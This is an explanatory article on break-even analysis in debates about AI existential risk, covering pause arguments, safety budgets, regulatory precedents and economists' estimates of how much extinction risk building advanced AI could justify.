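# Break-even analysis in arguments about AI risk

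## What break-even analysis asks

Break-even analysis is a way to assess a decision when one of the numbers behind it is uncertain or disputed. The analyst calculates the value at which two options would be equally good, then judges whether the true value is probably higher or lower. A business uses the method to find how many units it must sell to cover its costs. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, explains that regulators use it when they cannot put a price on what a rule would achieve. In arguments about AI risk, the disputed number is usually a probability that nobody can measure directly.

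That probability, called p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. People use the term loosely, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the person giving it states the outcome and the period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sets that figure beside others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in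 *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

A person's estimate of AI risk is a poor guide to whether they support a pause in AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", the software developer Armin Ronacher wrote in *P(doom)* (2026) that he was strongly opposed, although he shared Amodei's observations and most of his concerns. People whose estimates are far apart can also support the same policy.

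Lukas Gloor (2024) made the second point in a short forum post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*. He himself put the risk of ruin at 70%. But he was frustrated that critics treated a pause as an extreme measure that only great confidence in disaster could justify, which turned every discussion into a quarrel about the level of risk. He argued that if the risk were "only" 5%, and there were a robust argument that a five-year pause would lower it to 4%, pausing would still be better on balance, even though some people would die in those years whom advanced AI might have saved. He thought the key question was whether a pause would reduce the risk at all, and he asked what would have to be true for continuing AI development to be the better choice.

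The replies disputed other parts of the argument. One commenter thought 5% far too high. Another objection was that if campaigners try and fail to stop one model after another, and nothing terrible follows, people may ridicule the idea of a pause by the time one is needed. The commenter who raised it would not have backed a pause movement at that point even if the risk were 5%. Gloor agreed that timing matters. He also conceded that a pause might be politically hard to end, or might let a country with worse values catch up, and said the comparison should be with the best pause anyone could realistically get.

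These people could have that exchange without agreeing on p(doom). They had moved from asking what the probability is to asking how high it must be for the conclusion to hold, and then to what a pause would achieve.

### Expected value and the break-even value

The answer to the "how high" question comes from expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $50 has an expected value of minus $5. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses expected value to consider whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive.

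That sum holds if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If it falls by 0.1% of its starting value, from 10% to 9.99%, the expected saving is a tenth as large, about 800,000 lives. Writers on AI risk often don't say which they mean.

Gowers has only a benefit in his sum, and a decision needs a cost as well. So take an invented case. A safety rule costs $2 billion, and it could avert an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. Write *p* for the probability of the accident without the rule and *q* for its probability with the rule. Doing without the rule has an expected cost of *p* × $100 billion. Adopting it has an expected cost of *q* × $100 billion, plus the $2 billion. The two are equal when

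(*p* − *q*) × $100 billion = $2 billion, so that *p* − *q* = 0.02.

The rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 2 percentage points. That figure is a break-even value, which is the value of one input at which two options are equally good when all other inputs stay fixed.

Whether a rule breaks even doesn't depend on the starting probability. A rule that reduces the risk from 5% to 3% breaks even, and so does one that reduces it from 50% to 48%. Gloor could therefore set his 70% figure aside, because his argument needed a fall of one percentage point, which is possible from a baseline of 5%.

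The starting probability matters again if people think of the rule as removing a *share* of the risk, which is often more natural. A rule that halves the chance of the accident achieves the required 2-point reduction only if that chance was at least 4% to begin with. This 4% is the break-even probability, at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. For a rule that removes a tenth of the risk, it is 20%. For a rule that removes only a hundredth, the calculation gives 200%, so the rule isn't worth adopting however likely the accident is. Two people who put the chance of the accident at 6% and 60% can therefore both support the rule that halves the risk, but only the second has reason to support the one that removes a tenth.

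The 2 points also depend on the cost and the loss, and estimates of either may be poor. The required fall in probability is always the cost divided by the loss:

| Cost of the rule | Accident does $50 billion of damage | $100 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| $2 billion | 4 points | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| $5 billion | 10 points | 5 points | 1 point |

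Doubling the cost doubles the hurdle, and doubling the loss halves it. The hurdle varies by a factor of fifty across the table, though no entry looks outlandish. Using a table like this is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result changes when its inputs change. Analysts usually change an input and see what happens to the result. In break-even analysis, they start from the point where the conclusion changes and solve for the input that produces it.

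### Probabilities, weights and evidence

People solve for different kinds of unknowns, and the answers are easy to confuse because they can all be written as percentages or plain numbers.

The most common unknown is a probability, or a change in one, as with the safety rule.

Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about what matters. Break-even analysis then looks for a break-even weight, the share of importance given to one criterion or source at which a ranking or verdict reverses. Suppose one AI system scores 90 for usefulness and 60 for safety, and its rival scores 70 and 80. If safety gets a weight *w* and usefulness gets the rest, the totals are 90 − 30*w* and 70 + 10*w*, which are equal at *w* = 0.5. Anyone who gives safety more than half the weight should prefer the rival. The 50% measures priority, not probability, and no experiment could show that a person's own weight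 is wrong.

Break-even analysis can also work out how strong evidence would have to be to change someone's mind. Someone who puts the probability of the accident at 1%, and accepts that the rule would halve the risk, opposes the rule because 1% is below the 4% break-even point. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 4% is odds of 1 to 24, so the evidence would need a Bayes factor of 99 ÷ 24, or a little over 4, to bring this person to the break-even point. A failed safety test that is five times as likely if the accident is coming as if it is not would be enough to change their mind, but one that is only twice as likely would not.

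### How it differs from estimates, forecasts and limits

A break-even value is how likely an accident must be for a rule against it to be worth adopting, and it is easily mistaken for an estimate of how likely the accident is. An analyst who finds that a rule breaks even at 4% may think the actual probability is 0.1% or 40%. A newspaper that reports that experts "put the risk at 4%" has mistaken the threshold for their estimate.

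Forecasts are a stricter kind of estimate because events can count for or against a forecaster's record. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found many experts' predictions too vague to check, so he tied predictions to something measurable, set a deadline and waited. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is about the death of all humans. Events can't test a break-even value in this way. If the accident happens, the rule still needed to lower its probability by 2 points, and that figure is wrong only if the arithmetic or an input is wrong.

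A forecast and a break-even probability must be for the same event, since the usual next step is to compare them. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of everyone within ten years. The AI forecasters' figure is for about a billion deaths by 2050. Neither matches a break-even probability for human extinction this century.

A forecast can also be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Break-even analysis starts from the decision and works back, which gives some protection against forecasting the wrong quantity, but only if the analyst has described the decision properly.

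Regulatory risk thresholds differ from break-even values because somebody has to impose them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a "predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary", and a risk threshold as one that refers to the probability and severity of harm. A government that announces "no more than a 1% chance of an accident on this scale" has set a risk threshold, which stays at 1% until the government changes it, whereas a break-even value changes automatically whenever a cost or loss estimate does.

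A regulator could use break-even reasoning to set its limit but might still have grounds to depart from the result, because the people who bear the risk may not be those who gain from taking it, or because the regulator may want a margin for error. There is no settled practice. In late 2024, Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 experts, including one about basing risk thresholds on cost-benefit analysis. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should have a justification but reached no consensus on what it should be. They also worried that AI companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay under a limit. Anyone who wants a particular verdict from a break-even analysis faces a similar temptation, and can skew the costs as well as the probability.

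### What the arithmetic leaves open

Someone still has to judge whether the true value lies above or below the break-even value. The $2 billion and $100 billion figures set the break-even value at 2 points, but judging whether the rule cuts the risk by at least that much requires evidence about the rule. This judgement is often easier than estimating an exact figure. A person who can say only "somewhere between 5 and 30 points" can still conclude that the reduction exceeds 2 points. If everyone's range falls on the same side of the break-even value, their disagreement about the exact number doesn't affect the choice.

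The other open judgement is whether the model behind the calculation is right. The safety rule looked simple because the example assumed only one possible accident, of one possible size, and no side effects from the rule. If the rule also delayed $1 billion worth of useful products, its true cost would be $3 billion and the hurdle would be 3 points.

The omissions are bigger with a pause. On Gloor's figures, a five-year delay cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, which would save about 82 million lives in expectation if we count only people alive today. But during the delay, people would die whom medicine from advanced AI might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which comes to about 310 million in five years. On this crude count, which treats every death alike, the pause loses more lives than it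 saves if having AI five years sooner would have prevented more than about 26% of those deaths. Few people expect medicine to advance that fast, but the belief is not absurd, so Gloor's "clearly" seems a little strong. If we also count the loss of future generations, and this makes extinction at least as bad as 31 billion deaths, the pause is better even if AI would have prevented all 310 million. The two counts use the same probabilities and differ only in whether they include future generations.

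Bostrom uses a different model and gets a much higher number. Counting only people now alive, he finds that launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%. This doesn't contradict Gloor's 5%, because Bostrom compares an immediate launch with never launching, while Gloor compares going ahead now with going ahead five years later. When Bostrom allows for delay in his own models, he too finds that under many assumptions a short pause before full deployment is best.

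## Break-even probabilities in medicine, regulation and AI safety budgets

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Regulators and security analysts use versions of the same calculation, and researchers have recently applied it to spending on AI safety.

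### The treatment threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease. Write *B* for the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *C* for the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment then has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. These are equal when

*pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, so that *p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*).

The doctor should treat if the probability is above this value, called the treatment threshold. With *C* = 1 and *B* = 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. *C* and *B* can be measured in days of healthy life or any other unit, since only the ratio of harm to benefit matters.

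A doctor who follows this rule will treat many healthy people. Among ten patients who each have a 10% chance of the disease, one on average has it and gains 9 units, while the other nine lose 1 unit each. The treatment breaks even although nine of the ten didn't need it. Similarly, someone can support a precaution against an AI accident while thinking that the accident probably won't happen.

The same formula applies to the earlier safety rule, which halves the chance of a $100 billion accident. *C* is the rule's $2 billion cost. If the accident would otherwise happen, the rule prevents $50 billion in damage on average, so *B* is $48 billion after subtracting the cost. The threshold is again 4%.

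*B* depends on how well the treatment works, just as the rule's break-even probability depended on the share of the risk the rule removed. If a drug's side effects do 1 unit of harm to every patient and a cure does 10 units of good, the threshold is 10% for a drug that cures everyone with the disease and 20% for one that cures half of them.

Pauker and Kassirer extended the method in 1980 to the choice between treating at once, testing first and doing neither. If a free and harmless test gives the right answer for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the test can change the decision only for patients whose starting probability is between about 1.2% and 50%. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the probability under the threshold, and above it,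 even a negative result leaves the probability over the threshold. The range is narrower for real tests, which cost money or carry some risk of harm.

Doctors can usually estimate *B* and *C* from clinical trials. Regulators often have good figures for a rule's costs but almost none for its benefits.

### Rules whose benefits have no price

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version advises agencies that can't quantify an important benefit to ask how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the rewrite and reinstate the 2003 text.

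Cass Sunstein, a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defended break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). An agency that lacks a number for a benefit could refuse to act or simply assert that the benefit is large enough. Sunstein thought break-even analysis was better than either, because it makes the agency say what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost. He called the result a conditional justification, which critics can challenge by disputing the stated condition.

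The Justice Department used break-even analysis for its 2010 standards on access for disabled people. One standard required more clear floor space beside the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that wheelchair users could move onto it from the side. The department could put a price on the time this would save, but not on greater safety and independence, or on sparing people the humiliation of needing help. In rooms with outward-opening doors, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by roughly $33 million a year. The department expected about 677 million uses a year by people with the relevant disabilities, so the standard would break even for these rooms if the unpriced benefits were worth just under 5 cents a use.

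Few people would say that using a toilet safely and without help is worth less than 5 cents. In rooms with inward-opening doors, the shortfall was smaller, about $19 million a year, but it was spread over fewer than 9 million uses. The break-even value was therefore about $2.20 per use, which is more than forty times as high but still looks modest. The department had to decide only whether dignity is worth more than these sums, without putting an exact value on it.

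For its 2012 rule on sexual abuse in prisons, by contrast, the department had an estimate of the harm but no good estimate of how much abuse the rule would prevent. It put the harm at about $52 billion a year and the cost of full compliance at about $470 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented a little under 1% of the abuse.

Amy Sinden, another law professor, is more skeptical of the method. In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), she examined the Environmental Protection Agency's analyses of its major rules and found that about four-fifths left out benefits the agency itself considered important. She objects that break-even analysis requires some idea of the size of the missing benefit. Suppose a rule on a chemical costs $200 million, and the agency values each cancer death prevented at $10 million. The rule breaks even if it prevents 20 deaths. But if toxicologists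 have no idea whether it would prevent two deaths or two thousand, knowing the break-even number doesn't help the agency decide whether to adopt the rule.

Sunstein had anticipated this difficulty. An agency that can't estimate a rule's benefit may still have an upper or lower bound. If the evidence supports at least 50 deaths prevented, the rule passes, and if it supports five at most, the rule fails. The agency can also compare the benefit with known cases, such as a similar harm that people or courts have already valued. When the bounds fall on either side of the break-even value and no comparison helps, he accepts that the method can't settle whether the rule is justified, though it shows which missing fact matters.

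I find it hard to see this as a full answer to Sinden, because bounds and comparisons are themselves a grip on the benefit.

Small AI accidents resemble many software failures and industrial accidents whose costs people have already estimated. Human extinction has no past case, and the only bounds nobody disputes are that no one dies and that everyone does.

### How many attacks would justify the spending

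Counterterrorism has a similar problem, since successful security measures leave few attacks to count. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks there would have to be for the extra money the United States had spent since 2001 to pay off. They put the increase in domestic security spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45% of the expected losses from terrorism. The break-even attack rate is the cost divided by the losses that the spending prevents per attack:

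attacks per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of losses prevented).

For an attack like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, which might have done $100 million of damage, the break-even rate is $75 billion ÷ $45 million, or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was far out of proportion to the threat.

The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. With the same cost and the same 45%, attacks that each do $5 billion of damage would have to happen 33 times a year for the spending to break even. Attacks that do $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September 2001, would have to happen about 0.8 times a year, or once every fifteen months. Actual attacks have been far less frequent, but the formula counts those that would happen *without* the extra security, so a defender of the spending can say that it deterred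 them. That would mean the United States would otherwise have suffered about eight more attacks on the scale of 11 September in the decade after 2001. The break-even rate can be much lower still if the attack considered is a nuclear weapon in a city.

A budget can also fail a break-even test as a whole even though some of the measures it funds would pass. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, and air marshals about $180 million. If saving a life is worth $10 million, the doors are worth their cost but the marshals are not. The measures grouped under "AI safety" differ from each other at least as much as doors and marshals do.

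### RAND's studies of AI risk measures

In October 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. According to RAND's summary, it examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson (2026) explains in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that he and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies for AI incidents that might cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. The largest would matter nationally, but all of them would fall well below a national or global catastrophe.

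These analogies draw on known cases, as Sunstein recommends. They make the size of the loss easier to judge. They help less in estimating how often such incidents will happen, because companies have only recently begun to let AI systems act on their own.

Prevention lowers the chance of an accident, while mitigation and response reduce the damage if one happens. Suppose a $2 billion emergency plan would cut the damage from the $100 billion accident to $60 billion without making it any less likely. The plan saves $40 billion if the accident happens, so it breaks even at a probability of 5%, compared with 4% for the $2 billion rule that halves the chance of the accident. At a probability of 6%, either measure is worth adopting on its own.

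Adopting both the rule and the emergency plan is a mistake, because once the rule has halved the chance from 6% to 3%, the plan saves an expected $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion) but still costs $2 billion. The plan then breaks even only if the original probability is at least 10%. An agency that evaluates each measure as if there were no other safeguards can therefore approve a set of measures that costs more than it saves.

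RAND followed this in March 2026 with *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, which considers a $10 billion programme. According to the description on the discussion site Society Speaks (*Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering*, 2026), the study uses break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

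Mueller and Stewart's formula gives a rough idea of what a programme of that size would have to achieve. The table below uses round numbers for illustration and is not part of RAND's analysis. It shows how many incidents would have to occur without the programme, over all the years its research is useful, for $10 billion of spending to break even.

| Loss per incident | Programme prevents a tenth of incidents | Programme prevents half |
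|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 20 |
| $100 billion | 1 | 0.2 |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.02 |

An entry of 0.2 means that a 20% chance of one such incident would be enough for the programme to break even. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide, which the insurer Parametrix estimated cost the largest US companies about $5.4 billion. A programme that prevented a tenth of AI incidents on that scale would break even if about 19 of them would otherwise occur, and one that prevented half would need about four.

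The answer changes fivefold between the left and right columns, and the share of incidents prevented is the hardest input to estimate. Research prevents an incident only if it succeeds, AI developers use the results, and those results would have stopped that incident. If the chances of these are 30%, 50% and 40%, the programme prevents 6% of incidents and needs about 167 incidents costing $1 billion each to break even. If companies would have paid for half of this research anyway, the government's money prevents only 3%, and the number of incidents needed to break even doubles.

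Research that makes AI more trustworthy might also make it more useful, and a calculation that counts only accidents leaves out this benefit. If AI adds $1 trillion a year to the economy, and the research raises that by 0.1% for ten years, the extra output alone covers the programme's $10 billion cost, before any discount for the delay. A sceptic about AI disasters could therefore support the programme, but might reasonably ask why companies that stand to gain so much wouldn't do the research themselves.

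Jackson makes a similar argument about competition between countries. He expects AI accidents to become normal in complex economies, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. Enough accidents could cancel the benefits of adopting AI, so Jackson infers that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still end up better off than the winner if it handles the accidents better.

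In an invented example, two countries can each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI. The leader starts two years early but loses 30% of the gain to accidents, which leaves $70 billion a year. The follower loses only 10% and keeps $90 billion. The leader is $140 billion ahead when the follower starts, but the gap closes by $20 billion a year, so the follower draws level after seven years. If the follower's precautions cost $10 billion a year, it needs fourteen years, and if they cost $20 billion, it never catches up. Jackson's scenarios assume large benefits from AI and leave out how the benefits and costs are shared within a country, so we can't use them to judge whether the people who suffer the accidents would accept the trade-off.

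Better loss figures would improve all of these calculations. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Pricing a specified disaster would fill in the loss column of the table, but it wouldn't measure how much of the danger a given research programme removes.

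### Jones on what survival is worth

To compare deaths from an accident with money, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are assumed to be willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000). Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what a particular person would pay to avoid certain death, which might be everything they own.

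The same calculation gives a break-even risk reduction for safety spending. At $10 million per statistical life, a programme that costs $1,000 per person breaks even if it cuts each person's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. For the US population of about 340 million, it would cost $340 billion. RAND's $10 billion comes to about $29 per person, so it would break even with a cut of about 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million.

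This is a far lower threshold for the same programme than 100 billion-dollar incidents. The incident table measures the research by its effect on costly but survivable accidents, whereas the second calculation counts a small fall in the chance that everybody dies. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction will find the first test needlessly strict, while someone who doesn't will give the second no weight. Relying on probabilities this small also raises general problems.

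In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to derive a much larger budget. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, an annual investment of 5% of GDP could be worthwhile, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". His formal model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers. He gives no weight to future generations in these calculations.

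Jones compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when, by his estimate, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that a similar investment could be worthwhile. Two things weaken the comparison. People still disagree about whether the pandemic restrictions were worth their cost, and the case is a useful benchmark only for those who think they were. There was also a clear reason to expect that staying apart would slow a virus, whereas no one has an equally well-understood way to make a superintelligent system safe.

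The conclusion depends heavily on the clause about effectiveness. The $100,000 is the value of removing the *whole* 1% risk, and spending might remove much less. The next table gives the starting risk at which 20 years of spending would break even under different assumptions about its effectiveness. The calculations use a GDP per person of $90,000 and ignore growth and discounting.

| Annual spending | Removes all the risk | Removes half | Removes a tenth | Removes a hundredth |
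|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.018% | 0.036% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 1% of GDP | 0.18% | 0.36% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 5% of GDP | 0.9% | 1.8% | 9% | 90% |

Someone who puts the risk at 2% should support spending 5% of GDP if it would remove half the risk, and oppose it if it would remove only a tenth. Two people who agree about the danger can easily differ that much about how well safety research works. But at a 2% risk, spending 0.1% of GDP passes the break-even test even if it removes only a hundredth of the risk. The case for some spending is much more robust than the case for Jones's upper figure.

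Breaking even also doesn't mean that a budget is the right size. To find the best budget, an analyst has to check whether the last dollar spent breaks even. Suppose the starting risk is 1%, and that the first 1% of GDP a year removes half of it, the next 1% removes half of what remains, and so on. Each step costs $18,000 per person over 20 years. The first is worth $50,000 and the second $25,000, but the third is worth only $12,500, so spending should stop at 2% of GDP. Yet a budget of 5% passes the break-even test as a whole, since it costs $90,000 and removes risk worth about $97,000. The last three steps cost $54,000 and are worth only about $22,000, but the net gain from the first two is larger than that loss.

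The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply to risks this large. Economists infer it from small risks, for instance from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying may not have $100,000 to pay to remove a risk a hundred times as large, so multiplying up from small risks can overstate what people would pay. It may also understate the stakes, because it treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 1% of the population, and many people think the first is worse.

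Jones has suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, could fund safety research (Stanford GSB, 2026). He sees the race between AI companies as an obstacle, because each company can reason that "even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen". A company that believes this puts the risk reduction from its own restraint at about zero, so no sacrifice breaks even, however high its p(doom). If all the companies slowed down together, the reduction might be a full percentage point, worth $100,000 to each person on Jones's figures. A GPU tax would apply to every buyer, so it wouldn't depend on one company acting first.

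## How much extinction risk would justify building advanced AI

Break-even analyses of safety budgets and GPU taxes assume that companies will build advanced AI. The same method can be applied to whether anyone should build it. An analyst can treat the launch as a gamble and calculate the largest chance of killing everyone that the benefits would justify. Published answers range from about 2% to 97%. They differ because analysts count different things as benefits and compare the launch with different alternatives, not because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

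### The rule for a one-time gamble

Suppose people have a single chance to build a powerful technology. If they decline, life goes on with some value *U*₀. If they build it and it is safe, life has a higher value *U*₁. If it fails, everyone dies, which counts as zero. Write δ for the probability of failure. Building then has an expected value of (1 − δ) × *U*₁, and the two choices are equal when

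(1 − δ) × *U*₁ = *U*₀, so that δ = 1 − *U*₀ ÷ *U*₁.

Building is the better choice if the risk is below this value, which depends only on the ratio of *U*₀ to *U*₁. A technology that makes life 10% more valuable justifies a risk of up to 9%. One that doubles the value of life justifies up to 50%, and one that multiplies it by ten justifies up to 90%.

The formula gives extinction a value of zero, but some outcomes could be worse. If a failed launch left people alive in conditions worse than death, the failure would have a negative value *D*, and the break-even risk would be (*U*₁ − *U*₀) ÷ (*U*₁ − *D*). For a technology that doubles the value of life from 1 to 2, the break-even risk falls from 50% to 25% if failure is as bad as success is good (*D* = −2). If failure would leave some people alive and well, *D* is positive and the break-even risk rises.

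### How much extra wealth is worth

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an AI raises economic growth to 10% a year while it runs, and each year of running it brings a 1% chance of extinction. People choose when to switch it off.

By the usual estimates, a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while the extra growth is worth 10%, so people should leave the AI on. But as they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth ten, the 1% risk cancels out the 10% gain, and they should turn the AI off.

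How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, reaching ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, over which a 1% annual risk adds up to a 33% chance of extinction.

That answer depends heavily on the annual risk. If the annual risk doubles to 2%, the first year brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so people should never switch the AI on, and the total risk they should accept falls from a third to zero.

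Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure how fast it falls with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. If a year of life at today's living standards has a value of 6, no amount of wealth can then raise it above 7. In Jones's model, people should in that case switch the AI off after four and a half years, when they have accepted a total risk of about 4%. At a risk aversion of 3, the maximum value is 6.5 and the acceptable risk is about 2%.

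He then considered a single, permanent choice, to which the rule 1 − *U*₀ ÷ *U*₁ applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. Each future year counts for 1% less than the year before. At a risk aversion of 2, the whole future is worth 325 in these units without AI and about 342 with safe AI, which gives a break-even risk of 4.9%. Even infinite wealth, delivered at once, would raise the value with safe AI only to 350 and the break-even risk to 7.1%.

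Longer life changes the result much more than wealth does, because extra years don't lose their value in the way that extra purchases do. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Suppose AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Before this change, discounting and the chance of dying together reduce the weight of future years of life by 2% a year. The lower death rate brings that down to 1.5%. When almost all the value of the future lies in the number of years people live, the break-even risk is therefore close to 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2, or 25%.

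| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In his 2025 talk on safety spending, Jones summarised these findings as break-even risks of 33% with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for more risk-averse people and 25% if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" figure fits a risk aversion of 3 better than one of 2, for which his paper gives 4% to 5%. With his other assumptions unchanged, a risk aversion of 1.5 gives a break-even risk of about 10% for growth alone and 34% if the death rate also halves. Economists can't measure risk aversion precisely, and changing it moves the break-even risk for growth alone from 2% to 35%, though it has much less effect if the death rate also halves.

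The simplest model also makes stopping look worse than it is, because it assumes the economy doesn't grow at all once the AI is off. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) allows ordinary growth of 2% a year to continue. In the almost logarithmic case with a 1% annual risk, this reduces the best running time from 37 years to 15, and the acceptable total risk from about 31% to 14%. The acceptable risk falls because ordinary growth raises *U*₀, and the better life is without AI, the less risk AI is worth.

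### A 97% risk for 1,400 years of life

Bostrom's figure is much higher almost entirely because he assumes people could live much longer. He takes people alive today to have 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

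He calls the 1,400 years conservative, and the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. With 700 years instead, the break-even risk is still 94%. The result does depend on a breakthrough against ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference between Jones's 25% and Bostrom's 97%. Jones halves the death rate, whereas Bostrom divides it by 35. Jones also discounts future years, but Bostrom's first model doesn't. If people care 3% less about each successive year, as Bostrom assumes in some of his later models, centuries of extra life lose most of their value and the 97% falls to 44%.

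Bostrom compares the launch to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He thinks a high risk could be rational because everyone alive will otherwise die. But the 97% figure doesn't show whether it is better to launch now or later. A patient who would choose a dangerous operation over no operation at all may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

### Now or never, and now or later

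The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, but few opponents of an immediate launch want to give up superintelligence for ever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence and predict that it would kill everyone, seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

If safety research reduces the risk over time, people can launch later at a lower risk. Suppose the current risk is *p*, a year of research removes a share *s* of it, and people have a chance *m* of dying from other causes during the year. Waiting costs them *m* × (1 − *p*), the chance that they die during the year although the launch would have gone well. It gains them roughly *s* × *p*, the reduction in the risk of the launch. If the prize is so large that the year itself hardly matters, the two are equal when

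*m* × (1 − *p*) = *s* × *p*, so that *p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *s*).

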